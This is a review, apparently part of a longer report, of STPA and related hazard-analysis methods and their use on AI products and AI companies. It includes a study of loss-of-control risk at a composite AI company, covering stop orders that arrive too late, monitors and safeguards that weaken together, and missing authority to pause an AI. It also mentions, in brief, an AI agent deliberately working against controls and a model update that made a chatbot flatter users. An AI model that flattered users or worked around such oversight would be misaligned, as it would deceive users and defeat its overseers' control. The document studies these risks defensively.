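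Koivisto points out that the cooling system is simple and has no automatic control, which made it a poor test of STPA's strengths. Leveson makes the same criticism of many published comparisons, and adds that the STPA teams are often beginners. Both points are fair, but many real systems are also simple, and many companies would be new to STPA. The Loviisa trial suggests that such companies should not expect much from STPA on a system of pumps and hand-operated valves.

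In a presentation on subsea equipment, Kim summarises two older applications of STPA. Japan's space agency tried it on an uncrewed spacecraft and found everything its fault tree analysis had identified, along with further hazards. Two people spent three months applying it to the American missile defence system after others had completed the standard analyses. They found so many flaws that the government delayed deployment for six months to fix them.

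The missile defence case is impressive because the analysts found the flaws before any accident, and officials took them seriously enough to accept a costly delay. But here too, others had already analysed the system, and nobody can say how many of the flaws would have caused harm.

The table sorts the main trials by the tests at the start of this section.

| Trial | Could the analysts have known the outcome? | Did another method have an equal chance? | Time spent on STPA |
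|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | No, nothing had happened yet | No | 26 engineer-hours |
| US missile defence | No, nothing had happened yet | No, standard methods came first | Two people for three months |
| Fertiliser plant | No, the organisers hid it | No, HAZOP had already missed the flaw | Less than half of HAZOP's |
| Reactor water pump | No, the organisers hid it | No result given for other methods | Not given |
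| NRC and aviation exercises | No, the organisers hid it | No, earlier reviews had missed the flaws | Limited exercises |
| Loviisa | There was no accident to find, only an existing risk model | Largely | Too long for the benefit, in Koivisto's view |

None of these accounts gives the number of false leads. Counting them would be difficult, because a scenario that never happens may have been impossible, merely unlikely, or prevented by an engineer. But researchers could at least have independent engineers check each scenario against the design and report how many are possible.

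### Hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how something turned out to overestimate how predictable it was. A structured method only partly reduces this bias, because the analyst still makes many choices. Holthaus says that a typical control structure at Google has 10 to 15 boxes. If 12 of them are controllers that can each give five commands, and each command can be unsafe in four ways, the analyst has 240 cells to fill in. An analyst who has read about the outage knows which cell to examine closely.

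The blogger behind Entropic Thoughts asked whether STPA would have revealed the problems behind a costly outage at Amazon's cloud service in advance, and answered yes, "even as an amateur outsider". The blogger may be right, but the cause of the outage was already public when the analysis began. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after their software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Most of the aviation experts believed that STPA would have caught the problems more reliably than current methods. They may also be right, but Thomas and Van Houdt had organised special discussions of the accidents and their causes during the project.

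Klein and colleagues say that STPA found additional problems in systems that had already had incidents. These problems are better evidence for the method than its explanations of the incidents, because the analysts did not know about them beforehand.

### Long lists and differences between analysts

With 240 cells to check, STPA produces long lists. If a quarter of the commands in the cells were unsafe and each had 14 possible causes, as in the reactor pump example, the analysts would have 840 scenarios. Koivisto found the number of scenarios large even for his simple cooling system, and noticed that it depended heavily on how far he merged similar causes into one scenario. Claims that one method found more scenarios than another therefore mean little unless the same person counted both lists by the same rule.

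STPA does not rank the scenarios, which matters most for a finished system, whose owner can't afford to fix everything. Nuclear plants instead use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely each combination of failures is. Koivisto explains that plant operators are often less interested in the overall accident rate than in how much each part contributes to the risk, since this shows where a limited budget will reduce risk most.

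Leveson instead treats risk as depending on how well the controls keep a system within safe limits. That fits the quota rightsizer, since nobody had a useful estimate of how often it would receive a wrong usage figure, and a simple notification to an engineer would have prevented the outage anyway. This approach is less helpful to a manager who has 840 scenarios and money for 20 repairs. To deal with this, Klein and colleagues plot possible fixes by impact and effort and look for those that have a large effect and take little effort. This is practical, but it relies on the engineers' judgement about impact, which is much the same as ranking by an informal estimate of risk.

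The results also depend on who does the analysis. In the NRC workshops, groups of about four or more people produced the most consistent results. NRC staff said they did not know how to judge whether an STPA was good enough, or how competent its analysts needed to be. This is a serious problem for a regulator, because a company could submit a long but careless analysis.

Thomas and Van Houdt warn that STPA has limited success without an experienced facilitator, and that learning the role typically takes years of practice on large projects. HAZOP also uses expert facilitators. But if every successful trial included a leading expert, readers can't tell how much of the success was due to the method rather than the expert.

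People with a stake in STPA wrote much of the favourable evidence. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook and is also an author of the reactor pump test and the NRC and aviation reports. Van Houdt was also one of the aviation project's sponsors. Google's staff use STPA and did not invent it, but they now teach it with Thomas, for example in the workshop *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026). Thomas (2020) said that he had selected the STPA results in an earlier comparison of four methods on a cooling system to show how the methods differ. That is reasonable in a lesson, but such examples should not count as evidence that STPA finds more than other methods.

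The amount of work STPA takes is a weaker objection to it than it may seem. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes an analysis that took two facilitators and the owner of a training programme about an hour a week for four months, or about 50 hours of work altogether. They called the result accurate but "not exhaustive". The older methods also take a lot of work. Ray Torok, a project manager at EPRI, told the NRC's advisers that an FMEA might run to 1,000 pages, much of it about failures with no bearing on safety. He guessed that engineers could reduce it to 100 pages if they first worked down from the accidents they wanted to prevent.

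### Combining STPA with fault trees

Torok's suggestion is one reason to combine methods. Another is that STPA finds unsafe commands but does not show which can cause an accident on their own and which also need something else to go wrong. Fault tree analysis is good at showing this, because software can calculate every cut set from the tree. A cut set is a set of events that together are enough to cause the accident.

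Williams and Clark demonstrated combining STPA with fault tree analysis on a small laboratory system in which a pump fills a tank and a valve lets water out. The tank drains if the valve stays open and the pump stops. An ordinary fault tree for this has seven basic events, all hardware failures. They then used STPA to find unsafe commands, such as "open the valve" when it should stay closed, and added them to the tree. The larger tree has 30 events and 176 cut sets.

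| What the cut set contains | Number |
|---|---|
| Only hardware failures | 12 |
| A hardware failure and an unsafe command | 68 |
| Only unsafe commands | 96 |

(The text of the paper also gives 120 for the last group, but only 96 fits the total.)

The most useful finding is that in 18 cut sets, all the unsafe commands come from a single device, either the operators' computer or a network switch. One computer sending unsafe commands could both open the valve and stop the pump, which would drain the tank. In the ordinary tree, draining the tank appeared to require two separate things to go wrong.

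This can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose the valve and the pump each have a 1% chance of failing during an operation. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If the computer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending both wrong commands, it is ten times as likely to drain the tank as the two hardware failures together. An analyst who used only the ordinary tree would leave out most of the risk. One who used only STPA would have both dangerous commands on a long list, but nothing on it would show that together they drain the tank.

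EPRI turned this approach into a procedure called HAZCADS, and *Demonstration of Integrated Hazard Analysis for Digital Reactor Trip Systems* describes a related one for the systems that shut reactors down. The combination does not supply the missing probabilities. Williams and Clark suggest setting the probability of every unsafe command to one, only so that the software can sort the cut sets. Engineers can then see which accidents a single device can cause and deal with those first, but they still have to judge how likely the device is to cause them.

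## Hazard analysis applied to AI products and AI companies

Most attempts to anticipate harm from machine learning concentrate on the model and follow no fixed procedure, according to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025). For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people who managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning systems at six companies. The interviewees typically looked for possible harms by brainstorming, reading about similar technologies and working through internal lists of questions. Four of the companies had formal ethics reviews.

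The interviewer took about five minutes to explain each method, using the example of a car tyre for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then asked for reactions. People liked the structure of both methods. Some already did something like FMEA, but STPA was new to most of them, and they wanted to see evidence that it worked before trying it. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". These first impressions are better evidence of the obstacles to using the methods than of the methods' value.

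The main obstacle was incentives, because companies reward product teams for launching products and a safety analysis can delay a launch. Another obstacle was that nobody knew how to estimate likelihood. One research scientist said of future risks that "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely".

That uncertainty about likelihood is a serious problem for the priority scores in an FMEA, which multiply ratings from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detection. If a failure scores 8 for severity and 5 for detection, its priority is 40 with a likelihood of 1 and 360 with a likelihood of 9, so it could rank near the bottom of the list or near the top.

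Neither method can settle whether a product should exist. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. A hazard analysis might make the software slightly safer, but it would not resolve the objection that this judgement should not be automated at all.

### An image generator analysed with both methods

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied both methods to software that makes images from written descriptions. The researchers interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such software and held workshops with 15 artists who used it. The lead author then spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis.

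| Stage | Failure modes listed with FMEA | Unsafe control actions listed with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with its filters | 14 | 16 |
| An artist using the finished product | 11 | 9 |

Each method produced 47 entries, but the totals mean little because the researchers did not try to make the lists complete. With both methods, they noticed that a filter for removing non-English text might also remove new English words, including words used mainly by particular social groups. The software might then be unable to draw what artists from those groups described.

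FMEA revealed this even though no part has to break for it to happen. The researchers considered four ways each step could go wrong: it could do nothing, too little, too much, or something unintended. Including the last two lets an analyst record harm from a part that is working.

STPA also identified problems between teams. In one, the team responsible for ethical requirements tells the product team what to filter after it is too late to build the filter. In another, the product team adjusts the image model without seeing what the output filter catches. The FMEA broke the work into processing steps and models, so it had no obvious row for either problem.

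The same person led both analyses, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to the other. The researchers checked their results against published work but not against the failures of a real product. They also found no good way to divide the model into parts, so their analyses cover everything around the model and treat the model as a single component.

### When an adviser becomes a controller

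*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to image generators and two medical systems. One is a Dutch program that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The other is a Canadian program that learns how much insulin to give each patient.

The sepsis program shows why testing a model is not enough. Its alarms could be accurate enough to pass an audit, and a doctor who trusted them too much or misunderstood one could still misdiagnose a baby. The program's role also depends on the hospital's rules. An alarm that doctors are free to ignore is feedback that helps them decide, but if they have to act on it, the program is in effect controlling them, even though its code hasn't changed. An analyst would have to redraw the control structure whenever the hospital changed this rule.

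Rismani, Dobbe and Moon based a guideline called PHASE on their experience. Analysts who follow it look for cases where retraining, updates or wider use of an AI system outpace its safeguards. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon overstate their point when they describe such cases as unique to AI, since Leveson has long warned that controls become inadequate as the system around them changes. The reminder is still useful, because few aircraft change as quickly as ChatGPT did in April 2025, when an update reached all its users within two days.

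Other researchers have used STPA to look for unfairness. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) counts unfairness as a possible loss and applies its approach to software that shortlists job applicants.

### An AI company as the system

An analyst can also draw the boundary around the company that builds the AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) argues for doing so. STAMP is Leveson's theory of accidents, and STPA takes from it the view that safety is a problem of control. Barrett and colleagues write that, on this view, each AI "might be operating exactly as it was trained" and still create hazards.

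The paper supports this with reasoning and an invented case, in which an intelligence agency uses AI to search chats for bomb threats. Better support comes from real cases, such as the pricing programs that raised profits as instructed and left customers paying more. Many of the causes listed in the paper lie with the people in charge. A company may keep a system running because it depends on the income, overestimate what the system can do, or react more slowly than the system acts.

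Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined a composite AI company whose engineers use its coding agent to work on its own software. By loss of control they mean that people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop changes made through AI in time to prevent serious harm. They based the company on public documents by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with laws and research. They assumed it already had security measures, monitoring, human review and a way to report incidents, and asked what could still go wrong.

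They used three methods, each suited to a different question. They did not try to calculate a probability, because there is no agreed way to break such an event into steps and there are no past catastrophes to count.

| Method | Question | What the analyst works from |
|---|---|---|
| STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) | Is the published plan complete? | Documents on how the company intends to run the system |
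| STPA | Which commands could be unsafe, and why? | A control structure |
| FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) | Can normal variation erode a sound design? | Ideally, observation of how people actually work |

### Duties without a named owner

STECA comes from a 2015 MIT thesis. It starts from a "concept of operations", a document that describes who will control what, often written before anyone has built the system. AI companies do not publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues compiled one from safety frameworks, system cards and laws. For each control action, they checked whether the sources named someone to carry it out and described the feedback that person would receive. They recorded missing information as a gap instead of guessing. They then compared the plan's requirements with outside evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and marked each as supported,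 violated or unknown.

The check of the plan turned up about 50 points where it was incomplete or inconsistent. The public documents say a lot about monitoring and enforcing rules but much less about who makes the rules. Four duties have no named owner:

- keeping the policy on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them every quarter
- pausing or restricting the AI
- reporting incidents

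The documents also describe several mechanisms that limit what the agent can do. These mechanisms can work correctly and still enforce outdated limits, but the documents do not state who writes and revises the limits.

The most striking gap is that the documents name an officer who may temporarily approve the company's internal use of a model before a full audit, but nobody who may reduce that use. OpenAI had a similar gap in April 2025, when no rule made testers' doubts grounds for stopping the update that made its model flatter users.

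A duty that no public document assigns may still be assigned inside the company, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. That is a weaker excuse for duties the law requires, such as assessing catastrophic risk, because outsiders need to be able to check them. But the researchers pooled documents from several companies, so a duty could count as assigned even if only one company assigned it. Any single company's published plan may therefore have more gaps than the combined plan.

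Even without STECA, an auditor who listed each duty and who was responsible for it might have found the four that were assigned to no one. STECA is probably more useful for finding gaps that appear only when an analyst compares two powers, such as the power to expand use and the power to reduce it.

### A stop command that arrives too late

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues drew a simple control structure in which a safety team oversees the engineers and the agent, the engineers direct the agent, and both the engineers and the agent change the company's code. Their main example of an unsafe control action is an order to stop the agent that comes after the agent has done harm. The order may be late because the safety team saw the danger but needed approval to act, or because the warning was waiting in a queue.

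An example with invented times shows how this can happen although everyone does their job.

| Step | Minutes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software raises an alert | 10 | 10 |
| Alert waits in a queue | 25 | 35 |
| Analyst reads it | 10 | 45 |
| Manager approves the stop | 30 | 75 |

If the harm occurs after 60 minutes, the order comes 15 minutes too late. Even if the analyst read the alert instantly, the order would still come after 65 minutes. Letting the analyst stop the agent first and ask for approval afterwards would cut the time to 45 minutes. In general, the delays must add up to less than the time it takes for harm to occur, so a company has to estimate both. It also has to accept some unnecessary stops and the lost working time.

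The hazard behind this example is that safeguards do not match what the model can do. The researchers derive the requirement that a company that discovers such a mismatch must strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. The company can't reliably restrict the model if nobody has the authority, so the gap that STECA revealed becomes a possible cause of the hazard in the STPA.

### Safeguards that loosen together

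FRAM was developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel for systems in which small variations in ordinary work combine into harm. The analyst describes the work as a set of functions, or activities, each with up to six aspects. For a review of new code, these could be:

| Aspect | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | The new code |
| Output | Approval or rejection |
| Precondition | The code has passed automatic tests |
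| Resource | The reviewer's attention |
| Control | The company's coding standards |
| Time | The deadline for release |

The analyst then connects the functions wherever the output of one affects another. Drawing these connections can be useful in itself. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reports that its researchers noticed several important functions missing from a service's specification while building the model. *Quantify resilience enhancement of UTS* (2017) explains that the "resonance" in the name refers to variation that spreads through the connections and grows until the system can no longer handle it safely.

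In the model of the AI company, one function sets the policies for how engineers use the agent, what the agent may do, how people review its code and what triggers an alert. The same pressures affect all these policies. People want to work faster, they tire of false alarms, and they trust an agent that has caused no trouble so far. Exceptions to the rules pile up, staff remove alerts that have never caught anything, and the same reviewers have to check more and more code. Each change is reasonable by itself, but all of them reduce the margin of safety.

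Suppose three safeguards check every change, and each misses 10% of the harmful ones. (The numbers are invented.)

| Situation | Average miss rate of each safeguard | Harmful changes that all three miss |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| One safeguard loosens | 20% for that one, 10% for the others | 2 in 1,000 |
| All three loosen | 20% | 8 in 1,000 |
| All three miss 10% in quiet weeks and 30% in busy weeks | 20% | 14 in 1,000 |

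The first three rows assume that the safeguards miss changes independently, so their miss rates multiply. A manager who checked one safeguard at a time would see its miss rate double, while the overall risk rose eightfold. The last row has the same average miss rate as the row above, but the overall risk is higher because the safeguards are weak at the same time.

Years without an accident can encourage this loosening. Barrett and colleagues warn that people may take a lucky period as proof that a rule was unnecessary. Suppose managers think the yearly risk of a serious accident is either 1% or 10%, and consider both equally likely. The chance of three years without an accident is 97% in the first case and 73% in the second, so after three such years the managers should still think there is a 43% chance that the yearly risk is 10%. To catch loosening early, Barrett and colleagues recommend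 regular audits and a safety check before any significant change.

A mismatch can also appear suddenly, when a company upgrades its agent but the monitoring is still set up for the old model. Over time, people can come to judge the agent's work against its own earlier code and tests, so its consistent mistakes start to look normal.

This kind of erosion happened at Uber, which removed the second employee from its test cars and rarely watched the videos of the one who remained. The argument that it also happens at AI companies rests so far on how their work is organised. FRAM is meant for work that analysts can observe, but Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how the work is supposed to happen.

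FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best in imperfect conditions and that nobody is working against the controls, so its results can't be used to rule out an AI agent deliberately doing so. The method normally assumes that technology behaves much more consistently than people do, but the researchers had to drop this assumption because a coding agent's output varies a lot.

### How far to trust the scenarios

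Carlucci and colleagues did not test whether any of the hazards they describe occur in practice. They also chose not to rank the hazards by severity or likelihood, which leaves the ranking to AI companies. That choice was honest, because they had no data on how often anything happens inside these companies and thought estimates would give a false impression of precision.

They did discard two of their early FRAM scenarios, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other because it turned out to be an ordinary software quality problem. But they also say that other analysts could have drawn a different control structure from the same documents and found different hazards.

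The researchers used one language model to generate candidate loss scenarios for each unsafe control action and a separate one to sort the scenarios into groups. They also used a model to suggest patterns for the FRAM. They warn that using models this way can skew which scenarios people consider, and they describe the results as candidates.

Using AI in this way saves a lot of labour, but it introduces hazards of its own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of a hazard analysis tool based on a language model. It showed, for example, that different model versions could produce two parts of an analysis without anyone noticing, and that the tool could email a report with unresolved errors. And if an AI company asks its own model to list ways that oversight of that model could break down, the list will be missing anything the model tends to overlook. Google's engineers stress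 that people have to drive the process, according to the company's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*.

A company could test the predictions with its existing records by checking whether exceptions to its rules have accumulated over the past year, whether each reviewer now handles more code, and whether reviewers still find planted errors. If all three had stayed stable, the theory that safeguards loosen together would look much weaker, at least for that company.

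### Which developers use these methods, and what the law requires

Little public evidence suggests that leading AI developers analyse their own models this way. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) examined how the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI describe the search for risks. The frameworks mention workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. The companies may also use methods they have not published.

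Google has the best-documented experience with STPA of any major AI developer, but has mainly used it to keep its software services running. According to Mylius, the claim that Google's pilot could have prevented four major incidents comes from a 2021 publication by Tim Falzone and John Thomas. Several of the researchers who analysed the image generator also worked at Google. They called their study a proof of concept, and it was not used to decide whether any product could launch.

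The law requires developers to assess risks but largely lets them choose how. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a threat is imminent. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies its AI Act, commits developers to evaluating and reducing systemic risks. A company could meet such duties with an STPA or with a well-organised series of workshops. The engineering association SAE International published a standard for STPA in March 2025, but no established risk management standard for general-purpose AI specifies when a developer should use it.

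Carlucci and colleagues want regulators to ask for regular measurements as well as written frameworks, because a framework can stay the same while the safeguards it describes get weaker. They suggest tracking how long it takes to act on an alert, how much AI-written code each reviewer has to check, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Some of these figures could help an attacker, so they propose publishing only summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence.

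These measurements would also be proxies. A company under pressure to shorten its response time might do so by dismissing alerts more quickly, so the auditor would need to re-examine a sample of the dismissed ones.
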